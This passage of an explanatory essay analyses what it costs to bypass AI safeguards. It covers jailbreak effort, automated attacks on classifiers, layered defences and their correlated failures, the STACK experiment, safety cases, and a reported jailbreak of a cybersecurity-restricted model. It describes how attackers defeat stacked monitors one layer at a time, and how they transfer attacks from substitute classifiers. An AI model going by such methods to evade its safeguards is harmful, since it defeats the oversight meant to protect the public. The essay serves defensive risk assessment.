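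The 3,700 hours in the early test include the time spent by everyone who tried and failed. For the oldest version in the table, the people who found universal jailbreaks reported spending an average of 27 hours each. The time a skilled attacker needs is closer to 27 hours than to the total, which measures how thoroughly people searched. A vendor who advertises thousands of hours of testing is quoting the total, so a buyer should ask how long the successful attackers took.

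Some jailbreaks also made the model's answers worse. Two that bypassed the oldest version lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 per cent in one case and 32 per cent in the other. Cunningham and colleagues don't consider this much of a defence, because the loss varied so much between jailbreaks that attackers could probably find some that lowered quality less.

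### Automation

These estimates assume that a person has to do most of the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against some of the best-defended systems. Davies and colleagues, who developed it, report that a successful search cost about $330 against the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about $210 against the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. The attacker could see only whether the classifiers had blocked each attempt. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they knew of no earlier fully automated attack of this kind that had succeeded against these defences.

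The $330 price leaves out most of the work behind the attack, so it doesn't contradict the thousands of hours that people spent attacking earlier versions. The researchers needed months to develop the method. Only the attack on the classifiers was automatic, and they used a jailbreak that people had found to get past the model's trained refusals. Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets, who might not be able to reproduce the work even from a published description. Davies and colleagues also withheld some of the details.

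The attack also needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, many of which the classifiers flagged. Davies and colleagues developed and ran the GPT-5 attack on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifiers flag half of 660,000 queries and the operator closes an account after 50 flags. An attacker would then need 6,600 accounts, which at $5 each would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. The same classifier is therefore more expensive to beat when the operator acts on its flags. Davies and colleagues recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately.

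The experiment against Anthropic's system tested the classifiers in place on 27 November 2025. Anthropic began its trial of the final version on ordinary traffic in December, so the $330 figure probably doesn't apply to it. The final version may still be vulnerable, however, since human testers and an automated search may find quite different weaknesses.

Automation changes the size of an attacker's costs and also makes part of them a one-time expense that can be spread across targets. If a method costs *D* dollars to develop and *r* dollars to run on each system, using it on *n* systems costs *D*/*n* + *r* per system. An attacker can expect to spend all of *D* on a company that is the only target, but can divide *D* among thousands of companies that use the same classifier.

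### One jailbreak, many users

A jailbreak is text or a procedure, so copying it costs almost nothing. Suppose somebody spends $14,200, about FAR.AI's lower bound for the two strongest models, and finds a universal jailbreak. If 1,000 people use it, the average cost is $14.20 each. The finder may also pay the whole amount and give the jailbreak away, so everyone else can use it for free once they find it online. A control that is too expensive for nearly every attacker to bypass alone can therefore fail against all of them if one rich, skilled or stubborn attacker finds a jailbreak and shares it.

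By contrast, a burglar who has learned to open a certain model of safe still has to work on each one for 30 minutes, in the building, with the alarm ringing.

The developer can limit the damage and raise the cost per user by fixing the weakness quickly, even if the original jailbreak is no harder to find. If 50 new people a day start using the jailbreak and the developer needs 20 days to stop it, 1,000 people share the cost. If the developer needs one day, only 50 do, and the average cost rises to $284. Publishing a jailbreak also lets the developer see it, so an attacker with a valuable one may prefer to keep it private. Fewer people can then use it, but it may work for longer.

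Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them word for word, because developers tend to block the exact versions that circulate widely. A fix like this may block less than it seems to, since the underlying technique often still works when someone writes it differently. When it does, the next attacker only has to rewrite a known technique, which may take much less effort than inventing one.

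Some developers don't even block the exact jailbreaks that have been made public. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro. New versions can also be easier to break in some respects. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3, although the newer model had closed the biology weaknesses found by expert-guided search. The effort needed to bypass one version therefore can't be assumed for the next, even as a minimum.

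Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't fix copies that people already have, so the number of people sharing a jailbreak can keep growing. Users may not need a jailbreak, since they can retrain the model to remove its refusals and, as AISI notes, switch off any separate monitoring.

### Better tools for attackers

A safe's rating is based on a particular set of tools, so it becomes less relevant when thieves get better ones. Similarly, AI models are tools that can lower the cost of attacking ordinary computer systems, including the servers and networks that enforce restrictions on AI.

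In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported on a test that AISI calls Zero Energy. AISI built a simulated network for a fictional research company. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, and defences such as protected internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. AISI didn't plant an attack route. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details for the Windows systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

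OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. With the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, it took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60 per cent less.

The $168 figure is not the price of breaking into a real company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which an outsider would have to get past. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. This may be the most important difference, because 15 hours is plenty of time for a competent team to notice something. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and a router configuration mistake let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was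 small, had no real users, and used no cloud services.

The price could fall further. AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

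Assessments of this kind can also go out of date quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had earlier concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In Zero Energy, the same model defeated a network that its builders had hardened. The two tests used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so Irregular may well have been right about the targets it tested. But a company that had applied that conclusion to hardened networks in general would have been wrong within months.

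An attacker who can't get past a leading model's safeguards can also wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. In its 2025 evaluations of cyber skills, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones. Haigh gives a more recent estimate of 4 to 6 months and expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Safeguards on the leading models therefore give defenders time to repair their own systems before open-weight models have the same abilities. AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer". Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

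## What several layers add

Developers who accept that attackers can bypass each of their controls usually point out that an attacker has to bypass all of them. An attack that gets past one layer will often fail at another if the two have different weaknesses, so several imperfect layers can make a system much safer than any one of them would. The size of the benefit depends on how different the weaknesses are and on what an attacker can learn from each failed attempt, both of which the usual arithmetic leaves out.

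### The Swiss cheese model

The standard picture of layered safety comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. According to Flight Safety Australia, his theory of accidents grew out of a moment when he spooned cat food into his teapot while busy with a demanding cat. He realised the slip was neither intentional nor random, and went on to study how such errors combine with working conditions and the barriers meant to stop them. In aviation, those barriers include checklists, pilot licensing and air traffic control.

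In the Swiss cheese model, each barrier has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, named the model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) describes its development, which took about ten years and relied heavily on John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. AI companies have since adopted the idea. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites safety plans from Google DeepMind and OpenAI that rely on defence in depth.

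The model was designed for accidents, however. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article about its use in medicine, explains that the holes open and close at random and that the model emphasises randomness over deliberate action. An attacker instead looks for a place where the holes already line up, and can then use it repeatedly.

### Three calculations

Let *p*₁ be the share of attacks that the first layer misses, *p*₂ the share that the second misses, and so on. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all *n* layers is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*. Independence means that an attack which has beaten one layer is no more likely than any other to beat the next.

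Three independent layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Dung and Mai give an example with ten such layers, which let through one attack in ten billion. They add that if the ten layers always fail together, 10 per cent of attacks get through, the same as with a single layer.

Partial overlap is more realistic, and it weakens the defence more than one might expect. Suppose each of the three layers still misses 10 per cent of attacks, but 5 per cent of all attacks get past all three by exploiting a shared weakness. Each layer then misses about 5.3 per cent of the other attacks. If those misses are independent, only another 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 0.01 per cent of all attacks, get past all three. The total is just over 5 per cent, about 50 times the 0.1 per cent that would get through if all the misses were independent.

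Someone who tested the layers one at a time would measure a 10 per cent miss rate for each layer in both systems, and couldn't tell the systems apart. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely improve the second system. But if the company removed the shared weakness from just one of the three layers, so that this layer missed the attacks that had exploited it no more often than any others, the share of attacks getting past all three layers would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

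The third calculation concerns an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose there are three independent layers, and each lets through one in 100 attempts. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 100 × 100 × 100 tries, or a million. If he learns which layer stopped him, and can keep the part of his attack that already works while he changes the rest, he can solve one layer at a time, which takes about 100 + 100 + 100 tries, or 300.

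| Layers | Average tries, seeing only the final result | Average tries, solving one layer at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 million | 300 |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 |

Layers of defense work like the dials on a combination lock. Three dials with 100 positions each give a million combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click at the right number needs at most 300 turns.

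The figure of 300 holds only if the attacker can combine his partial solutions. If the change that gets him past the second layer means he no longer gets past the first, he has to start again, and knowing which layer blocked him helps him much less. Whether partial solutions combine has to be tested by experiment.

### The STACK experiment

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), from FAR.AI and AISI, tested this in *STACK* on a layered system they built. They put an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. Both classifiers were copies of Google's Gemma 2 prompted with instructions and a few examples, with no special training. This simple arrangement did better than the ready-made open-weight safeguards the team compared it with. They set all these systems to refuse 15 per cent of harmless requests, which is far too many for most products and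 gave the defence an advantage.

A standard attack that was not tailored to the classifiers made 40 attempts at each of a set of unambiguously dangerous requests and never succeeded. McKenzie and colleagues then attacked the components one after another and combined the results into a single attack, which got a fully harmful answer to 71 per cent of the same requests. Developing it took 507 hours of computing on high-end H100 chips.

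For this attack, the team assumed that an attacker could tell which component had blocked each attempt. This was realistic because Anthropic's service for Claude Opus 4 disclosed this at the time, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5. The team found weaknesses in both products by attacking their components separately. AISI's later automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers also dealt with the layers separately.

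McKenzie and colleagues also tried attacking the system without that information. They built a substitute system with classifiers based on a different model, developed an attack on the substitute, and used it against the original. The attack succeeded on 33 per cent of the requests and took 15 hours of computing. To save time, they had chosen the best candidate attacks by testing them on the original's individual components, so an attacker without that access might do somewhat worse.

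The rise from 0 to 71 per cent reflects more than the value of feedback, because the first attack wasn't designed to beat classifiers. A cleaner test would have compared the same adaptive attacker with and without feedback. But the experiment does show that partial solutions can be combined, though imperfectly, and the figure of 300 tries depends on combining them. The classifiers gave some protection even when they failed, because the parts of the attack meant to beat them sometimes distracted the model. As a result, the combined attack did worse than the standard one when the classifiers were switched off.

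Most of the recommended defences try to put the attacker back in the position of someone who sees only the final result:

- Make all refusals look alike, for instance by having the model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision.
- Run every request through all the stages after one has blocked it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which one did.
- Keep the classifiers and their close relatives private. A developer who releases them, or offers them as a separate service, gives attackers something to practise on.
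- Build the classifiers from a model that isn't public, or train them on private data, so that an attacker's substitute is a poor copy.

The first two measures use more computing power and make it harder for an honest user to find out why the system refused a request. They also wouldn't have stopped the attack developed on the substitute. McKenzie and colleagues say an output classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it would have stopped that attack, though it might have weaknesses of its own.

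### Why layers fail together

Reliability engineers have studied common-cause failure for decades. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) discusses the 13 root name servers that help computers find addresses on the internet, any one of which is meant to be able to keep the service going. Fires and hardware faults at different sites are nearly independent, so the chance that they disable all 13 servers is negligible. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server has 13 times as much work as for one. But if all the servers run software with the same hidden flaw, breaking into all 13 takes hardly more effort than breaking into one. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of protection unless the threat is specified.

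Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for two detectors, A and B. Let θ_A(*x*) be the chance that A misses a particular attack *x*, and *Q*_A the average of that chance over all the attacks that arrive. Define θ_B and *Q*_B in the same way. Even if the two detectors fail independently on each particular attack, the chance that both miss the next one is

*Q*_A × *Q*_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the attacks that are hard for A to stop also tend to be hard for B. As an invented example, suppose attacks are split equally between two types. Two similar detectors each miss 1 per cent of the first type and 19 per cent of the second. In a complementary pair, one detector has those same miss rates and the other has them reversed. All four detectors miss 10 per cent of attacks on average, and two independent detectors with that miss rate would together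 miss 1 per cent.

| Pair | First type missed by both | Second type missed by both | Equal mix missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar detectors | 0.01% | 3.61% | 1.81% |
| Complementary detectors | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The complementary pair does about five times better than independence would predict, because its covariance is negative. Its other advantage, which the averages don't show, is that an attacker gains nothing by choosing which type of attack to send. Against the similar pair, he could double his success rate by sending only the second type.

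We can also drop the assumption that the detectors fail independently on each attack. For each type of attack, the pair can't miss more than its better detector misses alone. The complementary pair therefore misses at most 1 per cent of attacks, while the similar pair could miss as many as 10 per cent. A buyer can calculate this limit without knowing how the detectors' failures are correlated, as long as the vendors report miss rates by type of attack.

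So the two best detectors aren't necessarily the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of making redundant parts different. Designers can keep the parts and their teams separate, require different methods, or choose each part to be strong where the others are known to be weak. Separation alone usually helps less than hoped. In experiments where teams wrote several versions of the same program, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The combined systems were still much more reliable, on average, than the individual versions.

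Two AI safeguards often have more in common than two programs written by separate teams, because developers tend to build safeguards from a small number of base models and train them on many of the same published attacks. Google's ShieldGemma, one of the ready-made safeguards compared in *STACK*, is a further-trained version of Gemma 2, which is also the base model for the paper's own classifiers. A company that used both would have two safeguards built on the same model. Two products from one supplier may also depend on the same update or the same misconfigured server.

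### Measurements on AI safeguards

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks on an AI agent fail together. The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges (three versions of Claude, plus GPT-5.5). Two of the judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the bad actions. Both missed the same 5.2 per cent, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their misses were independent. The text patterns missed 13.4 per cent on their own, but only 1.3 per cent of the bad actions got past both the patterns and one of those two judges, close to the 1.4 per cent expected under independence.

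Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers. Two judges that each miss 10.5 per cent and together miss 5.2 per cent count as about 1.3 layers, because 0.105 to the power of 1.3 is about 0.05. When Yang treated cases referred to a human as misses, any two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.4 layers and all four as only 1.65. The text patterns and one judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1. Mixing vendors hardly helped. In a test on part of the data, pairing a Claude model with a DeepSeek judge worked about as well as pairing it with a second Claude model.

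A check's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added. Extra patterns for cloud computing cut the pattern check's miss rate for bad actions from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. But the judges would have caught all of those additional actions anyway, so the extra patterns added nothing to a system with three judges.

Some actions are hard for any judge to assess, and Yang found that this difficulty alone could explain 32 to 62 per cent of the excess joint failures, depending on the method. The results therefore don't show that language models share a hidden flaw. They also don't show that text patterns are a good defence. An attacker can reword an action to avoid the patterns, and on a set of actions from an unfamiliar field, they missed 53 per cent even without an attacker. Yang didn't test attackers who adapt, and couldn't establish that the patterns and the judges are independent.

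Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use adaptive attackers. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, and ran automated attacks that took each safeguard into account. With no safeguards, the main attack succeeded on 74 per cent of harmful requests. Five of the seven made no clear difference, and a sixth lowered the rate only to 65 per cent. The seventh, a separate guard model, lowered it to 3 per cent. All seven together lowered it to 2 per cent, so nearly all of the protection came from the guard model. However, a different kind of attack got past the guard model 19 per cent of the time.

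Alotaibi and Ahmed then removed the guard model and attacked the other six safeguards as a single system. In separate tests, the attack had beaten all six on 47 per cent of requests, so one would expect it to beat the combined system at the same rate. It succeeded on 57 per cent. The combination still did better than the strongest of the six alone, but by less than half the expected margin. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member.

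As in Yang's study, much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier than others. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, and no pair of safeguards clearly agreed more than those two runs did. The exact figures may not apply to a modern system, which would have a better-trained model and perhaps better-chosen layers. But a calculation based on separate tests was too optimistic in every case where the comparison could have shown a difference.

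Similar concerns apply to the methods developers use to give a model safe goals. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods against seven general ways they might fail. For example, companies might not accept the loss of performance a method causes, or AI abilities might advance too suddenly for it. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these weaknesses, and that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method whose weaknesses differ from those of other methods to a more reliable one that shares them. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure failure rates, so it can suggest where to look for common causes of failure but not how large their effects are.

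*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law, recommends separating safeguards by mechanism, by model and by organisation. Yang's results suggest that the mechanism matters most. If so, a restriction such as the office assistant's mail permission should complement a detector, because wording that gets past the detector does not affect the restriction.

### The case against another layer

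Extra layers also add false refusals. If three layers each refuse 1 per cent of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they refuse 1 − 0.99³, or almost 3 per cent. An office that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day would have about 297 blocked, compared with 100 for a single layer. If the three layers always made the same mistakes, the total would stay at 100. Overlap therefore limits false refusals but also reduces the protection each extra layer adds, so the layers that add the most protection are also likely to add the most false refusals.

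A layered system can refuse more harmless requests than separate tests of its safeguards suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one refused 60 of the prompts, but the assembled system refused 83. The other 23 were refused only by the full system because two of the safeguards changed the model's input, which affected its answers. Ordinary requests would cause fewer refusals than these prompts, but combining the separate results made the system look better than it was, as it did in the estimate of security.

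A company can reduce false refusals by blocking a request only when at least two of the three layers flag it. With independent layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks and refuse 1 per cent of harmless requests, false refusals fall to about 0.03 per cent. However, 2.8 per cent of attacks then get through, compared with 0.1 per cent when any one layer can block. The company can also compare the three layers with a single layer strict enough to refuse 3 per cent of harmless requests. If the single layer stopped as many attacks, the other two would be a waste of money.

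A second objection is that safety equipment can cause accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults combine in unforeseen ways in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and that adding safety devices makes such systems more complex. In 1966 the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partly melted after a metal plate that its designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

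AI controls can introduce faults of the same kind. The office assistant's output check has to read every outgoing message, including the confidential ones, so a flaw in the check could expose the material it protects. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each layer independently misses 10 per cent of attacks and also has a flaw that lets a further 0.1 per cent get round the whole system. Two layers let through about 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 per cent of attacks, and three let through about 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 per cent. A fourth brings the total to about 0.01 + 0.4 = 0.41 per cent, which is slightly worse. Real layers tend to miss some of the same attacks, so the best number of layers could be lower than three.

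People also behave differently when they know they have a backup. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security. Each guard may be less careful because others are watching, managers may take more risks because they feel protected, and any new guard might help a thief. Similarly, a company that has just bought a second classifier might let its assistant write to customers. If the classifier halves the chance of a leak but the assistant can reach four times as many outsiders, the company may end up less safe.

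Responsibility can fall between organisations too, as when neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that their test machines were connected to the internet.

Human reviewers are especially likely to have this problem, because designers often make them the last layer. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 passed 47 of the 560 bad actions to a human instead of blocking them. If the human catches all 47, the miss rate is only 1.4 per cent, the best of any check. If the human approves them all, it is 9.8 per cent, which is about average. A reviewer who assumes that the software would have blocked anything truly dangerous could raise the miss rate from 1.4 to 9.8 per cent.

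None of these objections shows that one layer is better than two. They apply most strongly to the fourth or fifth detector in a row, particularly if it resembles the earlier ones and nobody has tested the whole system.

### Layers that act after a bypass

The layers discussed so far are meant to prevent an attack from succeeding. Other layers detect a successful attack, limit the damage, or help the company recover. Nuclear engineers have long used both sorts. As Dung and Mai point out, a power plant needs surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment. To detect an attack on the office assistant, the company could set an alert for when somebody opens the salary list at an unusual hour. To limit the damage, it could deny the assistant access to files it doesn't need. To recover, it might change a leaked password or restore deleted files from a backup.

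Layers that limit the damage from successful attacks can be worth more than another attempt at prevention. Suppose that 5 per cent of attacks get past three classifiers through a shared weakness, and that a successful attack costs the company $100,000. The expected loss is $5,000 per attack, and a fourth classifier with the same weakness would not reduce it. The company could instead install an alarm that catches 80 per cent of successful attacks early enough to reduce the loss to $10,000. The average successful attack would then cost 0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $100,000 = $28,000, and the expected loss would fall to $1,400 per attack, though the company might still find that unacceptable.

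Detection also makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. In the earlier example, three layers each let through one try in 100. Suppose each blocked try also carries a 1 per cent chance that the operator notices and shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who can beat one layer at a time is then about as likely to be shut out at each layer as to get past it, so his chance of beating all three is about one in eight. If he sees only the final result, his chance is about one in 10,000. Hiding which layer blocked an attempt and acting on blocked attempts reinforce each other. Neither helps much against an attacker who can practise on a private copy, and an attacker who can easily open a new account isn't shut out for good.

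A layer with a different purpose can still share a weakness with the others. If the alarm and the input classifier use the same model to decide what looks suspicious, an email that fools one may well fool the other. An alarm based on something else, such as the number of files opened in an hour, is less likely to fail at the same time as the classifier.

Recovery also depends on the kind of harm. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but it can't make the stranger forget the salary list. If a chatbot gives someone usable instructions for a weapon, detection may help the police find that person, but the developer can't take the instructions back. Most of the protection against harms like these has to come from the layers that act before the chatbot answers.

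## How much remaining risk is acceptable

Whatever layers a company installs, some attacks will probably still succeed. Security specialists disagree about whether a control that stops 99 per cent of attacks is good enough, and much of the disagreement arises because they are picturing different attackers and harms.

### The dispute over 99 per cent

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", disagrees with the people who keep telling him that a defence which works 99 per cent of the time is worthwhile because no security fix is certain to work. His counterexample is SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor can type text that the database will treat as part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this by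 sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text.

Willison says parameterised queries protect his systems completely against SQL injection. If he forgets to use one somewhere, he can correct the mistake and restore that protection. If the remedy worked only 99 per cent of the time, he argues, nothing people do online with SQL databases would be safe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison applies the same standard to products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

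Anthropic has argued the opposite, though about jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not currently possible for any developer. The company therefore tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and monitors its models so it can quickly shut down attacks that work.

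These positions conflict less than they seem to. A parameterised query is a restriction that works because a database can keep commands and data apart, which a language model can't. For some of an agent's actions, a restriction such as the mail permission can do a similar job. Willison's standard is fair there, and a vendor who sells a 95 per cent detector as a substitute for an available restriction fails it. But no restriction can determine whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous, so the developer has to choose between an imperfect detector, no detector, and no product, and needs to know how much harm the remaining 1 per cent could do.

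### What a 1 per cent failure rate adds up to

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 99 per cent after about 460.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts for an even chance of success | Attempts for a 99% chance |
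| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 99.4% | 14 | 90 |
| 1% | 63% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 6,900 | about 46,000 |

If a control is improved to let through a tenth as many attempts, an attacker needs about ten times as many to succeed. This is an obstacle if each attempt costs money or risks a ban, but not if a free script can make all the attempts overnight.

How much remaining risk is acceptable depends as much on the type of harm as on the number of attempts. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts against a company's chatbot, all of which would succeed without a filter, and that the filter has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the attackers want rude text, the filter cuts the number of embarrassing replies from 1,000 to about ten, which removes nearly all the harm. If they want to steal a customer database, the first success causes almost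 all the damage, and the filter only lowers the chance of a theft from 100 to 99.996 per cent.

If the company could limit the thieves to ten attempts, the chance of a theft would fall to about 10 per cent. If the thieves could make 1,000 attempts, the company would need a filter a hundred times better to keep the chance that low.

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, which is often untrue of real attempts. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block a rejected email every time the stranger resends it. A 1 per cent success rate might also mean that one attacker in 100 has a trick that always works while the other 99 never succeed. An attacker picked at random then has a 1 per cent chance of success however many times he tries. But an attacker who learns from his failures can do better than the formula predicts.

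A public challenge run by Fernando Irarrázaval shows that a real attack success rate can be far below 1 per cent. He invited people to email an AI assistant and make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. Willison, in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that nobody got the secret in 6,000 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, the odds against this result would have been about 10²⁶ to one.

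The result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate of one in 2,000. At that rate, there would be an even chance that at least one of another 1,400 attempts would get the secret. The result also applies only to the sort of people who took part, and participants in the larger competition described earlier breached all 13 models. Even the failed attempts cost Irarrázaval $500 in model use, and Google suspended his account because it was receiving so many emails.

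### Safety cases

Help with a weapon differs from both the rude text and the stolen database because most people who get a dangerous answer will do nothing with it, and those who try to use it may need hundreds more answers and months of work. A success rate doesn't measure how much harm to expect from these people, but a developer can try to assess it in a safety case. *Defence Standard 00-56*, from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which quotes this definition, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model can't help with the harm or, if it can, that the controls keep the risk low enough.

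*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. The developer has to show that its assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, measured for instance in deaths or dollars a year. It is concerned with novice attackers, who each have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

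The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many each member succeeds with in a given number of hours. Banning red-team accounts during the test would make the results erratic, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second team sets this time by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

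The developer then converts these hours into risk:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The assistant's contribution is the value of *R* with the assistant minus its value in a world without it. Safeguards change *p*(*t*) because someone who has to hunt for jailbreaks takes longer to make the same progress.

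As an invented example, suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, but only if they finish the work. With an unrestricted assistant the work takes 60 days, and eight people would persist that long. Safeguards add 90 days, and only one person would persist for the full 150. The expected number of successful attacks then falls from 0.8 to 0.1 a year. If 0.05 a year would have happened without the assistant, the number attributable to the assistant falls from 0.75 to 0.05.

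In this example, anyone patient enough gets past the safeguards. The safety case can still succeed because it depends on how many people are that patient. The calculation can't determine whether 0.05 attacks a year is acceptable. Someone has to decide that, and the decision should depend on how bad an attack would be and what the public gains from the assistant.

### Response time

The 90 extra days disappear if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. The risk then climbs gradually towards its level without safeguards, because the work itself still takes 60 days. In a simulation with illustrative settings, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The developer in their example promises to act within one month of seeing the risk rise, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant.

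That leaves the developer about two months to notice the jailbreak, which may not be enough if a few people share it privately. So the hypothetical developer pays for reports of jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

These intervals are estimates, not measurements. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and much of the supporting evidence is expert judgement. They warn that a developer who makes every assumption pessimistic may raise false alarms. They also leave open what to do about harms that need only a few requests or happen within days, since the developer would respond too late. Cyberattacks can be among these harms. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to break into AISI's simulated company network. The developer of a model with such abilities can't rely on having a month to respond,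 so it has to show in its safety case that jailbreaks are hard to find or that they reveal little.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government had to decide whether one jailbreak made a model too dangerous to leave on the market. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers meant to block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests.

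Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable and Mythos. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing them to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person (quoted in News Times, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that night.

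Accounts of the hours before the order differ. Fortune (2026) reports that after a call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company had no earlier warning and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

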